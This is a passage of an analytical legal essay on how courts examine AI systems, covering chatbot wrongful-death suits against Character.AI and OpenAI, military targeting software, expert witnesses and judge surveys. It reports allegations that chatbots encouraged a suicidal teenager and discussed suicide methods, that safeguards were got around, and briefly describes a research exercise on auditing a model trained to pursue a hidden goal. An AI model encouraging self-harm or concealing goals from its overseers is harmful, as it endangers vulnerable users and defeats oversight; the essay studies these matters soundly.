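In chatbot cases, the families complain about what the chatbot wrote, and the service has usually stored those messages. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google.

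*New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026) reproduces his last conversation, which is included in the court's opinion. He promised the character he would come home to it and suggested he could do so immediately. The chatbot answered affectionately and urged him to come. After his death, the exchange reads as encouragement, but the model may have been continuing a love story in which "home" had its ordinary meaning. We can't tell which from the log, or by asking the model now.

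Someone reading a chat log can also be misled about who wrote what. Character.AI let users edit a character's replies, and the company said Sewell had rewritten some of them to make them more sexually explicit. To check such a claim, a lawyer needs the original replies and the edit history as well as the final text.

In Garcia's lawsuit over a death that followed chatbot use, Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words and that product liability law did not apply to a service like Character.AI. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway held that the app was a product so far as Garcia's claims concerned defects in its design rather than the ideas it expressed. She could decide this without knowing what the model meant. The ruling let lawyers ask the people who built the app why it behaved so much like a person and what they had told parents about the risks. Conway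 also allowed claims that Google had supplied components and knew of dangers in an earlier model. At that stage she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, so she did not decide whether the chatbot caused the death.

On January 7, 2026, the parties announced a settlement on largely undisclosed terms, so Garcia never got to ask those questions at a trial.

*Raine v. OpenAI* began in a California state court in August 2025. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, had died by suicide that April after long conversations with ChatGPT, which he had first used for schoolwork. His parents found the conversations on his phone. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and discussed suicide methods with him, and that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content but did not end the conversations.

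In its November 2025 response, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It said ChatGPT had told him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had been at risk before he used ChatGPT, and that he had broken OpenAI's rules by getting around the safeguards. It accused the family of quoting selectively and gave the court fuller transcripts under seal. Both sides' figures could be accurate, because a model can recommend a helpline in one message and undermine that advice in the next. A jury would need to read the conversations in order. No court had decided between the two accounts by the end of 2025.

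The monitoring records may matter more than the conversations. If the 377 flags existed, the family can ask who at OpenAI received them and why they had so little effect. An employee can answer those questions under oath, but nobody can say exactly why the model produced a particular sentence.

An expert could also restart a conversation from a chosen message many times and count how often the model gives a harmful reply. If 60 of 200 runs produced one, OpenAI could hardly call the original reply rare. But each reply influenced what Adam wrote next, so a rerun can test only the model's next message. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model he had used, from ChatGPT in February 2026, so the family would need access to a preserved copy.

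The companies can investigate the families too. OpenAI asked the Raines for documents about Adam's memorial service, including a list of attendees, and the family's lawyers called the request harassment. When the parties dispute what caused a death, a court may allow some questions about a teenager's other troubles, but it is hard to see what a list of attendees would add.

Rinkerman also describes *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation*, filed in May 2026, in which the widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. She says ChatGPT had no proper way to pass a dangerous conversation to a human, though her allegations are all untested. She considers this lack of human involvement a defect, whereas UnitedHealth's defense depends on a human having made the decision.

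### Why targeting decisions seldom reach a court

In 1988 the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system tracked aircraft and displayed them to the crew. It was not AI in the modern sense, but when relatives sued the government and companies that had helped build Aegis, they met obstacles that an AI case would meet too. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court held that the government was immune from claims over combat in wartime and protected the contractors for similar reasons, so nobody had to answer questions about Aegis in court.

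In a later case, two journalists sued the US government, claiming that it had put them on a list of people to kill. Leaked documents showed that SKYNET, a US program that searched phone records for signs of terrorist activity, had flagged one of them, Ahmad Zaidan of Al Jazeera. In 2018 a federal judge dismissed Zaidan's claim because he had not plausibly connected the SKYNET flag to the list. She let the claim of the other journalist, an American named Bilal Abdul Kareem, continue, but dismissed it after the government invoked its privilege to withhold state secrets. An appeals court later decided that Kareem had not plausibly shown that the United States was behind the airstrikes he had survived.

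Zaidan faced much the same circular demand as people who sue software companies. But a protective order can let litigants see trade secrets under restrictions, whereas a successful state secrets claim removes the evidence from the case altogether.

Relatives who live abroad have a further problem, because one country's courts generally can't try another country for what its armed forces did. The International Criminal Court can try individuals, but not governments, companies or programs. It would usually judge a commander by the information reasonably available at the time, so the software's recommendation would be relevant mainly as something the commander knew. A prosecutor would also need to prove a guilty state of mind, and a commander who sincerely trusted a bad recommendation may not have had one.

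### Weapons reviews and military inquiries

Governments can examine some of these systems before anyone uses them. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to check whether a new weapon or method of warfare would violate international law. Reviewers could ask for error rates and test conditions, and ask to see what the operator sees on the screen. But states review their own weapons, usually in secret, and lawyers disagree about whether the duty covers software that only recommends targets. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, though the United States conducts its own legal reviews of weapons.

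After a death, a military inquiry can often obtain evidence that a court can't. The Navy's investigators compared the data recorded by Aegis with the *Vincennes* crew's memories. Crew members had reported that the airliner was descending, but the data correctly showed that it was climbing. The investigators concluded that stress and a fixed expectation of attack may have distorted how the crew read the information.

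In 2003 a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Iraq-Kuwait border, killing both crew members. A British inquiry found that the Patriot system had mistaken the jet for an incoming missile, partly because its criteria for recognizing missiles were too broad. The soldiers made the final decision to fire and had about a minute to do so. The inquiry also criticized their training for not preparing them well to recognize false alarms.

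Neither inquiry let the relatives question anyone, and a military that investigates itself has reasons to protect its officers and equipment. Still, both inquiries published findings that would have been hard to obtain through a lawsuit.

Less is known about the AI systems that militaries use now. A US military official told Bloomberg in February 2024 that Project Maven software, which finds objects in images, had helped identify targets for airstrikes in Iraq and Syria that month. The official said people checked its suggestions. Israel's military has acknowledged using a system called the Gospel to help produce targets quickly.

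In April 2024, +972 Magazine, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that a program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike. At that rate, one person could review 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days. The military denied that it used AI to identify militants and said that its analysts examined targets independently. To decide between these accounts, a court would want the same records as in *Lokken*, such as how long each review took and how often the reviewers disagreed with the program, but no court appears to have obtained them.

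### When a human made the final decision

| Case | Human said to have decided | What that person could explain | Latest outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lokken* | Insurer's doctors | Their reading of the patient's records | Trial-ready date in December 2027 |
| *Benavides* | Driver | What he expected Autopilot to do | Verdict against Tesla, on appeal |
| *Garcia* | The teenager who died | Nothing, except through the log | Settled in January 2026 |
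| *Raine* | The teenager who died | Nothing, except through the log | No trial by the end of 2025 |
| Military targeting | Officer or commander | What the screen showed and what they checked | Cases rarely get past the first stage |

Cen and colleagues found that companies often resist disclosure by arguing that the software has little to do with the dispute because a human made the final decision. In *Lokken*, UnitedHealth objected to naming the people who developed nH Predict, arguing that the program did not decide coverage. The court ordered the company to name them anyway and left the question of the program's role for later in the case. That seems right, since a company could otherwise win the argument about the software's role by withholding the evidence of it.

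The defense may still work in front of a jury. In *Benavides*, it partly worked, because the jury assigned Tesla only one-third of the responsibility. But the driver's testimony also helped the plaintiffs by showing why he had relied on the car. UnitedHealth, by contrast, says that its doctors did not rely on the program at all. If the records confirm this, the doctors have no need to explain its predictions. But if they routinely followed the program, their inability to explain it would support the claim that it made the decisions.

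In the chatbot cases, blaming the human means blaming a teenager who has died and can't respond. The companies' employees can answer questions about the warnings, age checks and monitoring, and Judge Conway's ruling in *Garcia* directed the questions to those subjects. An officer who approved an airstrike could answer questions too, but courts seldom get to ask them.

The doctor in the triage case most resembles McGee, because the doctor admits following the recommendation. The family's lawyer could therefore ask what the hospital had told its staff about the model's accuracy, whether anyone had warned them that it could give a different answer if run again, and what happened to doctors who overruled it. The doctor could answer these questions without understanding how the model works.

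## Who is qualified to question an AI system

The family's lawyer can question the doctor without knowing how the triage model works, but testing the model requires someone who understands it. That person chooses which version to run, which facts to change and how to interpret the results, and the hospital's lawyer will cross-examine them about those choices. No single profession covers everything in dispute, and an expert in the statistics may have only a layperson's knowledge of pneumonia.

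### Matching questions to people

| Question | Who can answer it | What that person usually can't say |
|---|---|---|
| Was the advice medically sound? | Intensive care doctor | Why the model gave it |
| Did the vendor test the model on enough patients like this one? | Statistician | Whether intensive care would have saved this patient |
| Does age drive the output? | Machine-learning researcher | Whether age should matter |
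| Did the staff rely on the recommendation? | Human-factors expert, who studies how people use machines | Whether the recommendation was right |
| What did the vendor build, and what did it know? | The vendor's engineers | Whether the model is good enough, at least not impartially |
| Which of these answers matters legally? | Lawyer | Any of the above |

These people also need one another. An intensive care doctor, for example, should check the researcher's altered patient records before anyone runs them.

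The question about the staff needs an expert, but it is easy to overlook because it doesn't seem to need one. In the logs discussed earlier, doctors followed 394 of 400 recommendations against intensive care. A human-factors expert could give the same 400 records, without the recommendations, to doctors at another hospital. If those doctors refuse intensive care to about 390 of the patients, the original staff may well have reached the same view on their own. If they refuse it to only 250, the model probably changed many decisions. The comparison is rough, since the other doctors never see the patients and may work to different standards, but it is much better evidence than the agreement rate alone.

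In an article excerpted by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, Judge Xavier Rodriguez and Richard Lapp suggest people who could explain an opaque model to a court, including software engineers for the algorithm, the vendor's employees for the input data, and data scientists for the training. Nearly everyone on their list would have worked on the model. That suits a hospital defending the recommendation, but the family needs people who are free to say what is wrong with it.

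The Justice Department warned the committee that a party might have to pay one expert to vouch for an AI tool and another to give an opinion based on it. The family in the triage case might need four outside experts, who would cost $120,000 if each charged $500 an hour for 60 hours. A biostatistician who works on medical AI could perhaps handle both the validation study and the replays, but the hospital's lawyer would then focus on whichever subject the biostatistician knew less well.

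### How US courts judge an expert's qualifications

Under Rule 702, a witness can qualify as an expert through knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. The rule doesn't require a degree or a license. The judge decides whether the witness qualifies, often after the opposing lawyer has asked about the witness's background.

An expert's background has to fit the opinion they give. A professor who builds language models could explain why the triage model gives different answers to the same record, but a judge should not let the professor testify that the patient would have survived. Many states have a stricter rule for medical malpractice cases, requiring an expert to practice in the same specialty as the defendant. Software experts generally face no such requirement, partly because their field has no comparable system of specialties.

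Good qualifications also don't make a weak method reliable. *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) concerned a minivan tire blowout in which a passenger died. The family's expert, an engineer who had worked for Michelin for ten years, looked at the tire, felt it, and concluded that it was defective. The trial judge did not doubt his qualifications but excluded his opinion because the method was unreliable, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision. If a famous AI researcher read the triage model's explanation and declared it sensible, that opinion would deserve to be excluded too.

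There appears to be no widely recognized qualification for examining AI models in court. Professional bodies offer certificates in auditing and governing AI, but these mostly concern a company's procedures, and holding one doesn't show that someone can find a fault in a model. The Academy of Experts' *Guidance for Expert Witnesses on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* advises experts on using AI in their own work, which is a different skill from examining a model.

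Judges deciding whom to trust can consult the latest edition of the Federal Judicial Center's manual on scientific evidence, which added guides on computer science and AI. In a comment on draft Rule 707, the lawyer James Beck listed questions drawn from the manual, including what the system has learned to identify, how often it errs or invents facts, how anyone has checked its accuracy, and what its biases are. A would-be expert who can't say how to answer these questions for the triage model probably shouldn't testify about it.

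### The developer's knowledge and interest

The vendor's engineers know things that an outsider might need months to discover, such as which hospitals supplied the training records, which errors turned up in testing, and why the vendor dropped an earlier version. But their salaries, and often the value of their shares, depend on the product. The American Civil Liberties Union pointed out to the committee that a tool's documentation often comes from the company that sells it to the police, or from someone else who wants to stay on good terms with the government. For example, the developer of TrueAllele wrote most of the studies supporting his own program.

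The Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, wants courts to exclude a machine's opinion unless an expert can testify about its development, design, error rate and validation for the use at issue. It is reasonable to require this of the hospital when it offers the recommendation as proof. If a judge required the same of the family's expert, only people who had worked for the vendor would qualify. An expert who knows how to test such systems should be allowed to challenge the model without knowing how the vendor built it.

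Outsiders can be wrong for a different reason, which is that their tests may not match how the system is used. A university could test the triage model carefully and still miss a line about bed shortages in the hospital's own instructions. The Justice Department made a similar argument about forensic tools. It called an academic institution's general test meaningless because it doesn't show whether the tool works with a particular laboratory's equipment, staff and purposes. This is a reason to let the outside expert test the hospital's actual setup, but the department also called it unworkable to give opponents access for independent validation.

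In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could question the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not. One exercise with four teams is weak evidence that access matters, but the family's expert would be in the fourth team's position if the vendor allowed only a chat window.

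Independence is also a matter of degree. Many of the people who know language models best work or have worked for AI companies, or receive research money from them. An expert with no such ties may work for a competitor or testify against AI companies for a living. A judge can't find an expert with no interests at all, but can make sure the jury hears about each expert's interests.

It therefore makes sense to ask the engineers mainly about facts, such as what data the vendor used and which complaints it received, and to leave the evaluation of the model to an outside expert. Roth suggested that judges consider whether a company offers the parties research licenses. If it does, the expert can start work without first having to win a dispute over access.

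### Party experts and court experts

In US courts, the parties normally choose their own experts. A judge can also bring in technical help, in any of three ways.

| Role | Who chooses | Can the parties question them? | Who pays in a civil case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party's expert | The party | Yes | That party |
| Court-appointed expert under Rule 706 | The judge, who may ask the parties for names | Yes, before and at trial | The parties, in shares the judge sets |
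| Special master | The judge, after hearing the parties | Usually not, but they can object to the master's decisions | Usually the parties, in shares that reflect their means |
| Technical adviser | The judge | Usually not | No fixed rule |

A party's expert has a strong motive to look for faults. The engineer who found the hidden function in New York's DNA software was working for the defense, and a neutral reviewer with a fixed fee might have stopped earlier. The same motive also leads each side to shop for an expert whose choice of baseline favors it, and the jury then has to choose between two confident experts.

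A court-appointed expert would avoid much of this. The vendor could hardly call that person a hired gun and might worry less about leaks, so the expert could get access sooner. One set of tests also costs less than two. But jurors may give too much weight to an expert the judge chose, and if that expert makes a mistake, the parties need their own experts to notice it. Judges rarely appoint experts under Rule 706. *AI-Based Evidence in Criminal Trials?* (Gless, Lederer and Weigend, 2024) attributes this to the adversarial tradition, in which proving the case is the parties' job.

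A special master is someone a judge appoints to handle part of a case. In the triage case, a master with a technical background could settle disputes about which version the vendor must produce, watch the replays, and decide whether a requested log contains trade secrets. A busy judge may not have time to do this work well. The master couldn't decide the main factual questions in place of the jury unless the parties agreed.

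A technical adviser explains the subject to the judge privately and doesn't testify. In *Reilly v. United States* (1988), a case about a baby injured at birth in a Navy hospital, a federal appeals court accepted that the trial judge could consult an economist about damages, but it said such appointments should be rare. An adviser could help a judge follow an argument about attribution scores, but the parties might never hear what the adviser said, so they couldn't correct it. Appointing one would be odd when a family's main complaint is that nobody can question the model, since the family couldn't question the adviser either.

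### How German judges choose experts

In German criminal procedure, as Gless and colleagues describe it, judges must appoint an expert whenever they lack the knowledge to evaluate the evidence. The expert has access to the evidence and can test both sides' accounts of what happened. The defense can question the expert, request another, bring its own, or ask the court to remove an expert whose conduct raises doubts about their objectivity. The experts often come from state-accredited forensic institutes.

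Two other features of German law would help someone challenging an AI system. Judges must explain in writing which evidence convinced them and why, and an appeals court can reverse a verdict if the reasoning has gaps. In a 2020 case about speed measurements, the Federal Constitutional Court also held that the right to a fair trial in principle includes access to raw measurement data stored for the investigation, even if the data are not in the case file. Such access would give a defense expert data to examine.

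Gless and colleagues want US judges to borrow part of this system. They would revise Rule 706 to encourage judges to appoint an expert when scientific or technical evidence is in doubt. The judge would question that expert neutrally before the parties did, and the parties' own experts would testify afterward. Gless and colleagues admit they know of no data showing that German courts handle such evidence better.

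The German approach works best when experts in a field largely agree. German judges may rely on scientifically established findings that they can't check themselves, provided the relevant scientific community accepts the underlying principles. Researchers who study AI models still disagree about basic methods, so a judge's choice of expert may determine the answer. If the court's expert in the triage case used only one baseline, the court might never learn that another baseline reverses the result. A neutral expert also can't explain a model that nobody understands. Gless and colleagues similarly argue that even the best expert can't make a device's evidence more reliable than it is.

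A US judge could get much of the benefit by appointing an expert to run tests that both sides had agreed on, then letting each side argue about what the results mean. The expert would report the refusal rates at ages 61, 75 and 81, and both sides would explain to the jury why one comparison is better than another.

### People who can't afford an expert

The US Supreme Court held in *Ake v. Oklahoma* (1985) that a state must give a poor defendant access to a psychiatrist if the defendant's sanity is likely to be a significant issue at trial. Lower courts have extended this to other kinds of experts, though unevenly, and a federal statute funds experts a poor defendant needs for an adequate defense. A defendant facing an AI report would still have to persuade a judge that an expert needs to examine the report, often before any expert has seen it. A similar circular demand blocks access to the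 models themselves.

People who bring civil claims generally have no such right. Their lawyers often advance the experts' fees and take a share of any award, so whether a claim goes ahead depends on whether the lawyer expects to make money. Suppose the triage family has a 30% chance of winning $500,000 and the experts charge $120,000. If the family wins, the lawyer receives a third of the award and gets the experts' fees back. The lawyer's expected income is 0.3 × $166,667, or about $50,000, and the expected loss on the experts is 0.7 × $120,000, or $84,000. A sensible lawyer would turn the case down even before counting the hours of work. Claims over the deaths of elderly patients tend to be the least profitable, because an award for a death often depends partly on lost earnings.

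If a court-appointed expert did most of the testing, and the judge made the hospital and the vendor advance that expert's fee, the family might need to hire only its own doctor, for $30,000. The lawyer's expected loss on experts would fall to $21,000, and the case might be worth taking. Companies would object to funding an investigation of themselves before anyone had proved anything. The judge can shift the cost later, but the objection is partly valid if the claim turns out to be hopeless.

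Germany's system only partly solves the problem. In a criminal case, the state pays the court's expert, but a convicted defendant owes the money as part of the court costs. Defendants who want their own expert must pay in advance, or the expert can refuse to appear. In a civil case, the side that must prove a technical point usually advances the court expert's fee, unless it receives legal aid.

### What surveys of judges measure

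A judge has to decide whether the examination of the model was good enough, whoever conducts it. In *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 federal judges in December 2025, and 112 responded. About 62% of those who responded used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22% did so weekly or daily. They mostly used AI for legal research.

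Many of the federal judges surveyed had received no AI training from their courts. Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* says 45.5% of the judges reported that their court administration had not provided any, and 15.7% weren't sure. The legal technology site LawNext reports that about 39% remembered being offered training and roughly three-quarters of those attended, or about 29% of all respondents. Among district judges, who preside over most federal trials, only 16.7% had attended. The overall results have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, and results for any one type of judge are less certain. Judges with strong opinions about AI may also have been more likely to respond.

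In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center ran a larger survey for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules about deepfakes, which are realistic but false images, video or audio made with AI. It contacted all federal district, magistrate and bankruptcy judges and the judges of two specialized courts. Of the 931 judges who answered (a 45% response rate), only 15 had seen a party challenge an item as a deepfake.

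That figure can't include fakes that nobody challenged. One judge described a case in which an informant gave the government false recordings that led to the indictment of an innocent person. The court file for that person's case showed only that prosecutors had dropped it. The details came out in open court at the informant's sentencing.

Most of the judges without experience of such a dispute said they would want something from the challenger before looking into the challenge. Of the 679 who described what they would want, 240 would accept an argument for suspecting a fake and 283 would want some minimal evidence. Only 22 would insist on expert evidence, which helps challengers who can't afford an expert.

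Neither survey measured whether judges can tell a good examination of a model from a bad one. A judge who uses an AI research tool every week may never have had to ask how many patients over 80 were in a validation study. Experience with deepfakes does not help much either, because those disputes are about whether a recording is genuine, and the triage recommendation is undoubtedly genuine.

One judge in the survey by Jaitley and colleagues recalled that a law clerk, out of curiosity, had asked an AI tool for a memo and found that ten of the 11 cases it cited were fake. The clerk could catch this because lawyers know how to look up a case, but few lawyers have practiced spotting a badly chosen baseline. A more useful study would give judges two expert reports on the same model, one with a serious flaw, and count how many judges noticed the flaw. Sophia Gatowski and colleagues came closer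 in a 2001 survey that tested 400 state judges on their understanding of the *Daubert* factors. Very few showed a clear understanding of error rates.

### Experts who use AI

People who examine AI systems increasingly use AI themselves, and opposing lawyers have started to ask how. US courts have treated these uses differently. In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools* (2025), an engineer had finished his report on an allegedly defective log-splitting maul before he asked ChatGPT to confirm his conclusions. The judge saw "little risk" in this and let him testify. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, another federal court excluded a declaration by a qualified expert on misinformation and AI because it contained citations that an AI tool had made up.

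An expert witness's prompts to an AI system can be more damaging than the report it helped write. In a Texas lawsuit over a factory explosion, the victims' lawyers questioned an expert for the manufacturer 3M. According to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*, one of his prompts to ChatGPT was "Show how 3M is 0% at fault for the explosion at Watson Grinding." The lawyers claim that ChatGPT wrote more than 80% of his report. Even if the true share was much smaller, the prompt told ChatGPT what to conclude, and jurors can see that problem without an expert's help.

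Lawyers can use a prompt like this only if they can obtain it. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil*, the oil company wanted the prompts that an environmental group's expert, Naomi Oreskes, had used to select documents. The group said she had used only search terms, but her assistant had mentioned prompts in a sworn statement. Reason's *AI Prompts Used by Expert Are Subject to Compelled Discovery* reports that Judge Thomas Farrish treated the selection as part of the expert's method. He ordered the group to disclose any prompts, or to state formally that a diligent search had found no more. The family's expert should therefore save every prompt from the first day, including those that produced nothing useful.

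England may soon require experts to disclose some of this information without being asked. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, has recommended that experts disclose when they used AI to produce or inform a significant part of a report, according to So's *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (2026). Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, who helped lead the work, told experts in November 2026 not to wait for the rule. She expects them to explain their method and why AI was appropriate, but to name the tool only in exceptional cases. That seems too little, because an opponent who doesn't know which program an expert used has little chance of checking the result. Even a known program can be hard to check, as *Weber* showed.

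Judges can also give such evidence less weight without excluding it. In *Cornwall Council v M* (2026), an independent social worker used Microsoft Copilot to prepare assessments of a parent and of relatives who might care for the children. The judge gave the work little weight after finding that AI had influenced a significant part of it.

### AI help for the family's lawyer

AI might still be the most affordable assistant for a family with little money. It could search the hospital's logs, suggest which facts to change when replaying the decision, and draft questions for the vendor's engineer. Somebody then has to check its output against the records, as the investigators of the Hugging Face incident learned.

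Gless and colleagues go further and imagine software that checks other software. This "artificial counter-intelligence" would test a device by running a set simulation on the device's stored data. A court could require this test before admitting the device's output, or order it only when a party asked. No general tool of this kind existed when they wrote, and any such tool would itself need validation. Validating it might be easier than validating the triage model, because researchers can plant known faults in test models and count how many the tool finds.

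Using AI live in the courtroom is riskier. In November 2026, a lawyer in an Illinois employment case consulted AI on his phone to answer nearly all of Judge Nancy Rosenstengel's questions at a hearing. She wrote that he was "almost entirely dependent on it", according to Davis's *Federal judge says no to lawyers using chatbots in courtroom* (2026). He says he used AI responsibly. She did not punish him, but she has barred lawyers in her courtroom from using AI while presenting arguments at a hearing or trial.

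A ban on using AI for arguments may not cover a lawyer's questions to a witness. If the vendor's engineer gives an unexpected answer about the model's temperature setting, a chatbot could suggest a follow-up question within seconds. A bad question does less harm than a false statement to the judge, because the witness can correct it. But a lawyer who doesn't understand the engineer's reply will need the chatbot for the next question too. The older solution is to have the machine-learning researcher sit beside the lawyer and pass notes. That costs $500 an hour, but the researcher has already run the model and knows which answers the records contradict.
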